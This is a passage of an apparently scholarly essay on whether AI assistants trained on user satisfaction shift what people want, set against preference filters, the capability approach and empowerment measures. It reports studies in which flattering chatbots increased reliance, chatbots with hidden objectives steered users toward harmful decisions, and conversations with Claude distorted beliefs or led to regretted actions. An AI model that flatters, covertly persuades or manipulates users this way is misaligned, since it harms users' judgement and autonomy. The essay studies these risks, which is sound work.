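The researchers also randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. Users of the flattering chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than for users of the neutral chatbot. They were also a little less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 points compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people.

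This modest change in reliance appeared early and persisted for the three weeks, but people were using the chatbot throughout. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral one did. So the criticism in the comparison replies may account for part of what Cheng and colleagues found.

### Liking it less, wanting it more

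*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether AI changes what people want. It starts from a distinction in psychology between liking an experience and wanting to continue it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep seeking out something they enjoy less and less.

The researchers adjusted the internal activity of another Meta model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. The friendly versions joked, expressed emotions and showed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

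In the first conversation, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Users of the friendly versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. They became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, although four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. Moderately friendly versions had the strongest effects. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat friendlier than the unadjusted Llama.

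Because people were assigned at random, we can reasonably attribute these differences to the chatbot's friendliness. It is less clear whether they amount to a change in preference. Baber distinguishes a felt craving from a disposition to choose, and sadness at the end of a conversation seems more like a craving. An intention to seek AI companionship is closer to a preference, but people don't always do what they intend. A four-week trial also doesn't show whether people would still want AI companionship after a few months without the chatbot.

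The researchers made the chatbot friendly themselves, so the trial can't show that training on ratings would make a chatbot friendly. The early ratings suggest that it might, because a developer who trained on first impressions would choose a friendlier chatbot than users would enjoy later.

### Persuasion and hidden objectives

AI systems can change people's opinions when researchers instruct the systems to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems competed with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, the AI was more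 than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

Donating costs money, so this effect went beyond opinion. But the AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. If people gave more because they had learned more about the charity, a defender of informed preferences would welcome the change, provided the information was true.

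There is also some evidence that hidden influence works on personal decisions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when the chatbots had no instructions on which tactics to use. The experiment concerned particular decisions, not whether people's wants changed afterwards. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence of a lasting effect on beliefs, from a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

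### Recommender systems

Recommender systems had huge audiences long before chatbots did, but researchers know little about whether they change what people want. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changes to recommendation algorithms affected users' moods, beliefs and preferences, and conclude that current systems may already be able to manipulate people in simple ways. These studies are evidence of influence, but they don't show that a system changed people because doing so raised the score it was optimizing.

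The spread of clickbait and angry posts is better evidence that systems act on their incentives. A recommender rewarded for engagement gets more reward by promoting such posts, and companies have had to deliberately rank them lower. Carroll and colleagues think recommenders may have learned to favour sensational language and anger, but that the supply of such posts and the way they spread between users probably explain part of the pattern. Clickbait also needn't change anyone's preferences, since a person can click on a shocking headline, regret it and still want what she wanted before.

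Outsiders can rarely investigate further, because almost all popular recommenders are proprietary. When Twitter published parts of its algorithm, it withheld the trained model weights, which auditors would need most. A company that found manipulation in its own system would damage its reputation by publishing the evidence.

Even with full access, researchers would have to decide what to compare the recommender with. Without the recommender, a user might see posts in chronological order, a random selection or a competitor's recommendations, or might not use such a platform at all. Each comparison could give a different answer about how much the recommender had changed her.

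### Ordinary conversations with a chatbot

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or lead her to hand over judgements about what matters or actions that should express her own values. They mostly measured the potential for harm instead of actual harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person's values were before the conversation.

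Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted, often to a partner or relative, and came back regretting it. One typical complaint was "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case of distorted value judgements, the category nearest to a change in preference. But they could detect such a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, so finding none is weak evidence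 that it doesn't happen.

Users' ratings seem to reward influence that people don't notice and penalise influence that they come to regret. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations with ratings, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. Ratings would therefore not help the Rosa whom an assistant talked out of the course, because she is content with her decision.

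Companies usually train chatbots on more than raw ratings, often using a preference model, a reward function that predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over users' judgements and decisions. Choosing the answers that the model scored highest didn't much change how often such takeovers happened. The incentive for takeovers was therefore weaker than the thumbs-ups suggest, but the preference model didn't protect users from them either.

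These data come from one company's product. The researchers saw single conversations rather than following the same people over time, and they had no comparison group. Users often asked for the reassurance or instructions they got, so it's hard to separate Claude's influence from what they brought to the conversation. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether this was because Claude changed or because different people were rating it.

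### Why the decisive study is missing

Each kind of research lacks something that another kind has.

| Setting | Why the system behaved as it did | Whom it influenced | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Training on ratings | Language models playing users | Simulated choices and ratings |
| Experiments | Mostly researchers' instructions or adjustments | Volunteers, with a comparison group | Opinions, donations, reliance and intentions, over periods from minutes to four weeks |
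| Ordinary use | Developers' training and users' requests | Real users, without a comparison group | Beliefs and some regretted actions, within one conversation |

A decisive study would train a system on the satisfaction of real users, compare them with people who didn't use it, and measure what both groups wanted months later.

Nobody seems to have done this, partly for ethical reasons. Williams and colleagues note that repeatedly retraining their chatbots on real people's ratings would be very costly and might be unethical in the situations they simulated. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* likewise warns researchers against experiments that could do users long-term harm. An experiment that permanently talked Rosa out of her ambition would demonstrate a lasting change in preference, but it would also harm her. Researchers therefore mostly study mild influence over short periods, where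 lasting changes in preference are least likely to appear, so the lack of evidence for such changes is only a weak reason to think they don't happen.

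## Can the bad preferences be filtered out?

A preferentist can try to repair the theory without that study. The natural repair is to keep preference satisfaction as the goal but stop counting the preferences that cause trouble. Harsanyi's appeal to informed preferences is the best-known filter of this kind. Other filters depend on what a person wishes she wanted, how her preferences changed, or what she aspires to.

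A filter has to do more than remove bad preferences. If an assistant discards Rosa's wish for silence, it still needs some other preference to decide whether to mention the course. A good filter would also keep the same wish in the case where Rosa has thought the course over.

### Full information and sound reasoning

An earlier version of Harsanyi's filter, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, requires full information, careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. He calls the preferences that pass it a person's "true" ones. He thinks that when we say a man wants something bad for him, we can only mean that the want conflicts with his own deeper preferences. The filter therefore replaces a bad preference with another of the person's own.

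The philosopher Richard Brandt gave a fuller account of the process in his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*. A person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, and the desires that survive are rational. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy. It can remove a desire much as meeting many friendly dogs removes a fear of dogs.

Such a filter would restore Rosa's wish to take the course if the assistant had talked her out of it by telling her something false. It would work less well if months of praise for staying put had changed what she enjoys and how she sees herself. She might learn exactly what the assistant did, resent it, and still not want to go.

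In his later paper, Harsanyi describes unreasoned preferences as the result of conditioning, in which success strengthens a drive to act and frustration weakens it. This helps to explain the case in which Rosa gave up. He thinks conditioning usually benefits people, but it goes wrong when a response spreads to situations that merely resemble the original, as when someone resents a stranger whose accent recalls a bad teacher. If Rosa lost interest in all training because one hotel kept refusing her, careful thought might show her that this course is different, and her interest might return. But she could also know that the course is open to her, that it leads to better jobs and that the refusals caused her indifference, and still be indifferent, because no fact about the course contradicts a lack of interest in it.

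Superson argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* that deformed desires survive full information in the same way. The philosopher Susan Babbitt's explanation is that the usual tests assume a person has a sense of self that would support a full sense of flourishing, and that oppression can damage it. Suppose the woman who goes hungry so that her husband can eat learns how many calories she lacks and what this will do to her health. If she thinks his health matters more than hers, she may only use the figures to plan her sacrifice. On Babbitt's account, better information about her options doesn't change how she values herself.

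Harsanyi could reply that such a woman isn't in the right state of mind for rational choice, but he would then be asking for more than clear thinking, as Nussbaum argued about Vasanti.

Harsanyi's way of comparing people adds another difficulty, because it measures how much they want things partly by the risks they take for them. He thinks society should give high priority to helping someone study if that person risked his life to escape a despotic government that had tried to exclude him from higher education. Suppose Rosa once gave up a day's pay to apply for a place that she had a one in ten chance of getting. On Harsanyi's measure, the place was worth at least ten times as much to her as the day's pay. After years of refusals, she won't give up even an hour's pay for the same chance, so the measured value of the place falls and helping her becomes less urgent. Likewise, someone whom the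 despot had discouraged from wanting an education would have a weaker claim than the man who fled.

Harsanyi also uses empathy to compare how satisfied different people are. We imagine having another person's tastes, education, social background and cultural values, and ask how satisfied we would be in her place. This sensibly keeps us from judging a fish eater's dinner by our own dislike of fish. But if we accurately imagine being Rosa, we also imagine having lost interest in the course.

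### Laundering preferences for public decisions

A government can't take each citizen through Brandt's therapy, so it needs a cruder filter. In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, the political theorist Goodin compares two kinds. Output filters, such as constitutional rights, block certain decisions however many people want them. Input filters leave certain preferences out of the count. Goodin prefers input filtering, which he calls "laundering" preferences, because a government that counts a sadist's wish for cruelty insults the victim, even if a right then prevents the cruelty.

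Harsanyi excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when the people who hold them are fully informed. He thinks our duty to help others rests on sympathy, and sympathy can't oblige us to help someone hurt a third person. This would exclude an employer's spiteful wish to keep Rosa down, but not Rosa's own lack of interest, which may be the result of that spite.

Goodin tries to justify laundering by appealing to the person's other preferences. He borrows the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's example of a driver who fully understands the risks but refuses to wear a seat belt. Goodin reasons that because the driver has plans that depend on staying healthy, he has an implicit preference for safety, and that a government may act on it.

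This may be the most promising filter for the Rosa who gave up, because it relies on wants she still has. Perhaps she wants to help pay for her grandchildren's schooling and to stop lifting mattresses before her back gives out. Those wishes give her some reason to want a better job, and an assistant could point this out. The method fails if she has scaled back her other plans as well. It can also reach the right result for a poor reason. The woman who goes hungry wants to look after her family, which takes strength, so her preferences imply that she should eat more. But this values her health only as a means of serving them.

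Goodin also thinks people launder their own preferences when they decide things together. Anthropologists found that Thai villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and that they gave more weight to the community's interests during the discussions. That is usually an improvement, but it could hurt people who already ask for too little. If a meeting encourages everyone to put private interests aside, a woman like Sen's rural Indian wife, who thinks first of her family, may drop the few claims she would have made for herself.

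Sunstein's filter deals with adaptation directly. *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* quotes three categories in which he thinks the law should override the private preferences people show as consumers. One is collective judgements, such as considered beliefs and hopes for social justice, which may conflict with what the same people buy. Another is preferences that have adapted to undue limitations or unjust background conditions, and the third is addictions and similar habits.

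The Rosa who gave up has an adapted preference if the hotel refused her unjustly. A legislature that agrees with Sunstein doesn't need to know what she would otherwise have wanted. It can ban discrimination in training, so that women who still want a place can get one, and let Rosa decide for herself. An assistant has a harder task, because it has to respond to one woman who has already asked it to stop. The Rosa whom an assistant talked out of the course may not fit any of the categories, since nobody limited her options.

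### What people wish they wanted

A person's wishes about her own preferences can also serve as the filter. Frankfurt's addict craves a drug but wants to be free of the craving, and we can side with that wish. Goodin similarly proposes ignoring preferences that people wish they didn't have, and he sees this as a way of respecting their own preferences.

It is less clear that the higher-order wish explains our reaction to such cases. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self. Knobe reverses the case to argue that her second-order desire isn't what matters. Friedman's woman, who wants to leave the dishes and wishes she didn't, is a similar reversal. If we side with Sandra's wish but not with this woman's, we are relying on a belief that sobriety is good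 and servility is bad.

Ashton and Franklin separate several questions that Frankfurt's example combines. One is whether a person likes having a preference. Someone with a guilty pleasure may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. Another is whether they want to keep the preference, and they may want to keep even a guilty pleasure. They may also care how the preference changes. Rosa might be glad she stopped wanting the course and still object that an assistant talked her out of it.

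A person's preference about how her preferences change is the most useful one for filtering out manipulated preferences. Unlike Colburn's test, it doesn't depend on whether the influence was hidden. Ashton and Franklin hold that a person can know how a system is influencing her and still be manipulated, because she never gave it permission.

Ashton and Franklin contrast this with filters that consider only what caused a change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on users' past behaviour to predict how different recommenders would change their preferences. They then penalise a recommender for causing changes outside a range of "safe shifts", such as the changes that would have happened without the recommender. In simulations, their model predicted users' preferences and responses to new recommenders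 well. Ashton and Franklin object that the method defines natural change as what would happen under random recommendations, so it could penalise a change that a user had asked for.

Either method could catch the assistant that talked Rosa out of the course. Neither helps much with the Rosa who gave up, unless she misses her old ambition. If she does, Ashton and Franklin would fault a system for keeping her in a state she wants to leave. If she is relieved that the disappointment has stopped, her higher-order preference supports her indifference. Ashton and Franklin point out that people's wishes about their preferences are usually stable. A nearby fast-food restaurant changes what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. They add that a chronic illness can change these wishes too. Years of refusals seem more like a chronic illness, so they could also have changed what Rosa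 wishes she wanted.

### Who was in control of the change

The AI researcher Nora Ammann offers a filter for changes in values, which are more basic than a taste for one product. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that only some of these changes are legitimate, and that AI systems should avoid causing illegitimate changes or holding back legitimate ones.

On Ammann's provisional account, the legitimacy of a value change depends on how far the person determined the process and could slow it, stop it or redirect it, not on whether the new values are good. Suppose a man suspects that he is missing something in jazz and goes to concerts until he loves it, while a woman joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Both come to love jazz, but only his change was legitimate. Ammann finds it harder to judge a case where a recommender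 feeds somebody jazz videos until they become obsessed. Nobody coerced them, but they didn't set out to change, and the platform may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

The Rosa whom an assistant talked out of the course is closer to the recommender case than to the cult case. She could have closed the app at any time, but she couldn't redirect a process she didn't know about. The Rosa who gave up also had little control, since she couldn't make the hotel accept her. But Nussbaum had little control over whether she would become a great opera singer, and few people think anything is wrong with her losing that wish. Control is a matter of degree, so Ammann could say that Nussbaum's change and this Rosa's were both only partly self-determined. That doesn't explain why Rosa's case seems worse. I suspect it seems worse because the hotel treated her unfairly.

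Ammann's account doesn't supply a replacement preference. Even if Rosa lost her ambition illegitimately, an assistant that restored it without her involvement would be causing another illegitimate change. But if she starts to wonder about the course again after a friend takes it, the assistant must not, on this account, steer her back to her old indifference, as one that optimised her initial preferences might.

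### Aspirations instead of present wants

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose aligning AI to people's aspirations, because what people reward in the moment often differs from what they want on reflection. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but they rate chatbots higher for agreeing with them. Kazeev and Phan therefore want developers to train AI for competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call these four aims a floor, above which an AI may adapt to users and their cultures.

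They choose these aims because developers can check each one against something other than approval. Developers can compare an AI's claims with the facts, its advice with the results, and its stated confidence with its internal probabilities. Lawfulness here means supporting rules that apply predictably to everybody, which does not require approving of every existing law.

Kazeev and Phan's main example of adaptation is *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get jobs and services. Roughly nine in ten survey respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting jobs this way was common, and 54 per cent of citizens in Lebanon had used connections to get public services. Kazeev and Phan call such preferences rational adaptations to bad institutions and warn that an AI that encoded them would strengthen those institutions. Baber would probably call most of this constrained choice,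 since somebody who uses a cousin's influence to get a hospital appointment may well prefer a country where nobody needs to.

The floor works best against manipulation. Kazeev and Phan count an answer as dishonest if it misleads or strategically leaves things out to win approval, so an honest assistant could not have flattered Rosa out of the course. They also rule out lying to people for their own good. An AI trained only on results might learn that exaggerating a treatment's benefits makes patients more likely to follow it, so Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a limit on what the AI may do, which good results can't outweigh.

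The floor does little for the Rosa who gave up. Kazeev and Phan measure competence against the user's own goal, and hers is to hear no more about the course. An assistant that stops mentioning it does what she wants without lying or breaking any rules. The floor also does little for the woman who goes hungry if the assistant has told her about the risks and she still thinks that wives should eat last. Kazeev and Phan say that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark. They are confident that the floor would stop an AI from endorsing domestic violence or caste segregation, but it isn't obvious which of the four aims would do this. An AI could accurately describe the harms to a man who accepts them and still wants to keep his wife subordinate.

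### Does a strong filter assume a view of the good?

Filters that rely only on a person's own outlook tend to miss preferences that oppression has thoroughly shaped, because oppression has shaped the outlook too. Sunstein and Superson can exclude more of these preferences, but Sunstein needs a view about which conditions are unjust and Superson needs the premise that women have equal worth. This supports Nussbaum's complaint that the more demanding filters rely on a theory of value. Goodin partly concedes this. He thinks preferences can justify a good deal of filtering, but that going further may require "ideal-regarding" principles, which rank some wants above others for reasons independent of the person's own preferences.

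The best reply is that a filter can work with very few assumptions about what is good. Kazeev and Phan describe their floor as objective about means and not ends, and compare it with the philosopher John Rawls's primary goods, the things a person has reason to want whatever else she wants. Gerald Dworkin says the same about health in the case of the driver. A filter that restored only a wish for such things would cover most of the cases that worried Sen, because people need food and health for almost any plan. It would not restore Rosa's wish for the course, since plenty of good lives don't include one. A preferentist could accept this and say that hunger and a missed promotion call for different treatment.

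Even this modest assumption can be wrong about an individual. Harsanyi reports that Freud refused strong painkillers during his painful final illness because he wanted to think clearly. Most people would count freedom from severe pain among the things that help with any plan, but a filter built on that assumption would have been wrong about Freud. Designers can reduce the risk by letting a person's considered refusal override the assumption. But the woman who goes hungry may also have considered her refusal. To treat her differently from Freud, designers would need to judge how she came to value herself so little, and a theory that starts from her present preferences gives them no way to do that.

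So the reply keeps the filter but removes one of preferentism's attractions. Many economists adopted preference satisfaction because it seemed to spare them from judging what people should want. A theory that combines preferences with a few such judgements may be better, but it lacks this advantage.

### Can an AI guide the reflection?

Nobody can observe what Rosa would prefer after ideal reflection. An AI system could try to find out by taking her through the facts, but how it did so would affect her answer. *Constructive Alignment* cites evidence that asking people about their preferences helps to form them. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Their expressed preferences also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or price them.

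Brandt's method gives an AI even more influence, because it involves presenting facts vividly and often, as advertisers do. Every morning, an assistant could tell Rosa true facts about graduates' salaries, or about the graduates who went back to cleaning. If its developers reward it for satisfied users, it also has a reason to lead her towards the preference that is easier to satisfy. Kazeev and Phan's rule against strategic incompleteness forbids the worst of this, but an honest assistant still has to decide which facts to present first.

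A defender can answer that reflecting without an AI isn't neutral either, because Rosa's colleagues, her family and the hotel have all influenced what she thinks of the course. To find out how much her conclusion depends on who guides her, an assistant could present the same facts in different orders, encourage her to talk to her sister and to someone who has taken the course, and leave her time between conversations. If she reaches the same view each time, the assistant is less likely to have caused it. If her view changes with the order of the facts, the assistant should conclude that she hasn't made up her mind.

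Armstrong's test misses people who agree to anything. This test would expose them by varying the guide, because they would agree with each guide in turn. But it would miss somebody whose views an AI had already firmly fixed, and it would miss the Rosa who gave up, if she now stays indifferent however the course is presented. It would also be a lot of trouble for a hotel cleaner when only a few reminders are at stake.

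An assistant can respond to Rosa without settling the matter. Grill's *Respect for what?* suggests that respecting a person's will means respecting both her choices and her preferences, with some priority for informed and coherent preferences. On this view, Rosa's instruction counts because it is her choice, even if the preference behind it would fail every filter. The assistant can stop the reminders without concluding that the course would do her no good or telling the hotel that its cleaners aren't interested in training.

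## Should an AI serve people's capabilities instead, and would that be paternalistic?

An assistant that followed the capability approach could leave Rosa's preferences alone. It would ask whether she could take the training course if she chose to, and leave the choice to her.

This question is easier to answer because it is mostly about the world. The assistant would check whether the hotel has a place for her, whether the classes clash with her shifts, how she would get there, and what her employer would do if she enrolled. Only the Rosa with the vindictive employer would be penalized for enrolling, so these checks would distinguish her from the Rosa who thought it over. If the hotel would now accept both the Rosa who thought it over and the Rosa who gave up, the checks would not distinguish those two, but a capability-based assistant doesn't need to, because it tries to give both the same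 opportunity and lets either decline.

It does need to know a lot about Rosa's health, money, family and workplace. It also needs a way to decide which opportunities matter, since nobody can check all of them.

### London and Heidari's model of assistance

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turned the capability approach into a formal model of what it takes for an AI system to help somebody. A person has resources x, such as money, information or an AI product. What she can do with them depends on her own characteristics c, such as eyesight or literacy, and on social conditions s, such as bus routes or customs about who may go to the library. She chooses a way f of using her resources, and the result is a bundle b of functionings:

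b = f(x; s, c)

Her freedom, Q, is the set of all the bundles she could reach. London and Heidari pick out two parts of it.

- Her real freedom, Q*, contains the bundles that keep her above a minimum level of every basic capability. They take the basic capabilities from Nussbaum's list of ten. The minimums can vary with a person's characteristics, because some severe disabilities put certain levels out of reach.
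- Her best life plans, M, are the bundles that no other available bundle beats by her own considered values. She may care about several things, such as work and family, without being able to score them on one scale, so M can contain many different plans.

An AI system may interact with her only if it leaves at least one bundle in Q* and, for every plan in M, leaves her something she values at least as much. To give her a meaningful benefit, it has to improve her real freedom or her best plans. A smart speaker that saves her reaching for her phone adds to Q, but for most people it improves neither.

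In the model, society sets the minimums and the person decides the rest. This works well for the woman who goes hungry so that her husband can eat. If she would be beaten for taking her share, no bundle within her reach offers both enough food and physical safety. Q* is then empty, and adding such a bundle to her options would help her whatever she says she prefers. London and Heidari contrast people in her position with those who fall below a minimum although they could have met it, such as someone who gives up leisure for a job she loves. They think society should generally respect such choices.

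The model does less for the Rosa who gave up. If her job keeps her above the minimums, London and Heidari judge help by her own plans, and given her present values, the course adds nothing to those plans. They distinguish considered values from passing wants, but treat considered values as fixed and leave changes in them to later work. So their assistant would correct for adaptation when it has deprived someone of food or safety, and would otherwise do what a preferentist assistant would do.

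London and Heidari offer the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers. They do not intend software to apply it automatically, and they expect anyone who tries to automate it to face serious difficulties.

### Empowerment

AI researchers have a related quantity that a machine can calculate. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later. It is the channel capacity between the actions A and a later state S. In information theory, a channel is anything that carries a signal, such as a phone line, and its capacity is the most information it can carry. Here the person's actions are the signal and the world is the line:

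empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what the person did. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions.

In a deterministic world, her action determines the resulting state, so H(S | A) is zero and her empowerment is the largest value H(S) can take. If she can reach eight states, H(S) is largest when she is equally likely to bring about each one, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A second way to reach one of those states adds nothing. If a lottery picks the state regardless of what she does, her empowerment is zero, even though all eight states can still occur.

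Empowerment does not change when a person's preferences adapt. If Rosa stops wanting one of the eight states she can reach, her empowerment is still 3 bits. If the hotel bars her from that state, it falls to log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would therefore gain nothing by talking her out of the course, and would do worse by its own measure if it let the hotel close the course to her.

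### What happened when researchers tried it

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, ran what they believe was the first test of assistance by empowerment with real users. They began with a simulated person, hemmed in by heavy blocks on a grid, who was trying to reach a goal that the assistant couldn't see. One assistant guessed the goal from the person's moves. It always succeeded when it chose between two candidate goals and one of them was right. When the true goal was not among its candidates and blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid, it succeeded only 55 per cent of the time. Sometimes it put a block on the goal, and the person then stood waiting beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information. An assistant that moved blocks to raise the person's empowerment succeeded in every trial, but the person took 4.8 steps on average to reach the goal, compared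 with 2.6 when the other assistant guessed from a pair that included the goal.

Twenty volunteers then tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a software copilot. Calculating empowerment exactly would have taken too long, so the researchers rewarded the copilot for reaching states from which random steering could take the craft to widely spread positions. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent of the time with one that lacked this reward. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented people from landing.

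*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) moved to a harder task, a video game called Overcooked in which two cooks share a kitchen. In three kitchens, its assistant helped simulated cooks to scores of 72, 8.4 and 91, against 60, 6.0 and 39 for an assistant that tried to infer what the cook wanted. The method did not use the original definition of empowerment. It used "effective empowerment", which measures the influence of the person's actions as she actually behaves, instead of taking the maximum over every way she might behave. This is much easier to estimate, but it lets adaptation back in. Suppose Rosa can either take the course or stay as she is, and whichever she picks reliably happens. By the original definition she has 1 bit. If she declines 95 per cent of the time, her effective empowerment is

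−0.95 · log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 · log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

If she always declines, it is zero, and an assistant that maximises it loses nothing when her place on the course lapses.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to language models. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, they trained a coding assistant to write only the predictable parts of a program and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent said they would rather use it than a standard assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the standard assistant, and people accepted 8.1 per cent of them, compared with 6.2 per cent.

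An assistant that steps back at decision points seems a good way to help Rosa, but its training depends on a language model's guess about what a person will do next, and Rosa's most predictable response is to refuse again. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could take predictable actions on a person's behalf. Such an assistant would decline the course for Rosa without asking her.

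Each of these assistants served one person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to simulated grids and trained the assistant to empower only its user. In 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less influence than with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. Their everyday example is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms. An assistant that held training places for a hotel manager, in case the manager wanted to give them to somebody, would reduce Rosa's options in the same way.

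### Counting options and valuing them

Empowerment in a deterministic world depends only on the number of distinguishable outcomes. Economists had already argued about whether anyone can measure freedom by counting. In 1990, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three plausible rules for comparing sets of options:

- Two sets with one option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
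- A choice between two different options offers more freedom than having just one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that anyone who accepts all three must rank sets by the number of options they contain. Under the first rule, "only tea" and "only coffee" rank equally. Under the third, they still rank equally when juice is added to each, and repeating such steps shows that any two sets of the same size rank equally. The second rule then ranks larger sets above smaller ones.

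Pattanaik and Xu themselves noticed a difficulty with the rule. Someone who can travel only by train and someone who can travel only in a blue car have equally little choice. If both can also use a red car, the rule still treats them as having equal choice, although a choice between a train and a red car seems to offer more than a choice between two colours of car.

Sen objected that the options also have to be worth having. A person with three dreadful options has less freedom than a person with three excellent ones, and Sen thought nobody could say how much freedom a set of options offers without considering what people value.

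Empowerment has the same weakness. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant gives her a board of seven switches unrelated to her goals. At each step she can flip one switch or leave them all alone, so she can produce 8³ = 512 histories, which is 9 bits. Another assistant freezes the switches and lets her reach whichever goal she has, which allows only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches.

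Closing off options can also be the point of a choice. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. Helen likewise closed off options when she gave up her job to join a strict religious community. An assistant that only maximised her options would have tried to stop her, whereas Nussbaum would mainly want to know whether she could leave.

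Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure goals instead of states. For each goal g that a person might have, they estimate C, roughly the chance that she would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Leaving the delay aside, and with the setting they favour, her power is

log₂ Σ C(g)²

A person who can be sure of reaching any one of k goals has log₂ k bits. If Rosa could be certain of getting whichever she chose of her present job and a better one, she would have 1 bit. If the course led to the better job only half the time, she would have log₂ (1 + 0.25), or about 0.32 bits. The better job counts whether or not she wants it now.

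This measure also accounts for human error. People who have too many options often pick the wrong one, so an assistant that follows Heitzig and Potham would limit how many it offers, to about 19 if Boltzmann's β is 3 and their other settings are unchanged. It would also ask for confirmation before acting on some orders and give extra weight to whoever has the least power.

They don't list valuable capabilities, because they think such a list is difficult to compile, and they don't try to learn what people really want. But every goal then counts equally, so Sen's objection still applies. As a compromise, they suggest weighting goals by how likely the person is to have them. An assistant that learned those weights from Rosa's refusals would give the course very little weight, so her adaptation would again work against her.

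Pattanaik and Xu later suggested valuing options by the preferences a reasonable person in the same situation might have. That would keep the course on Rosa's list, because many reasonable cleaners want it. But someone would then have to decide which preferences are reasonable.

### The charge of paternalism

Nussbaum's list and Pattanaik and Xu's reasonable preferences both let other people judge what is worth having, so both can be called paternalistic. The objection is most serious when an assistant uses such a judgement to discount what a particular person says. Elizabeth Barnes complains that others tend to explain away what disabled people say about their own lives. An assistant would do the same to poor women if it took their refusals less seriously than rich women's.

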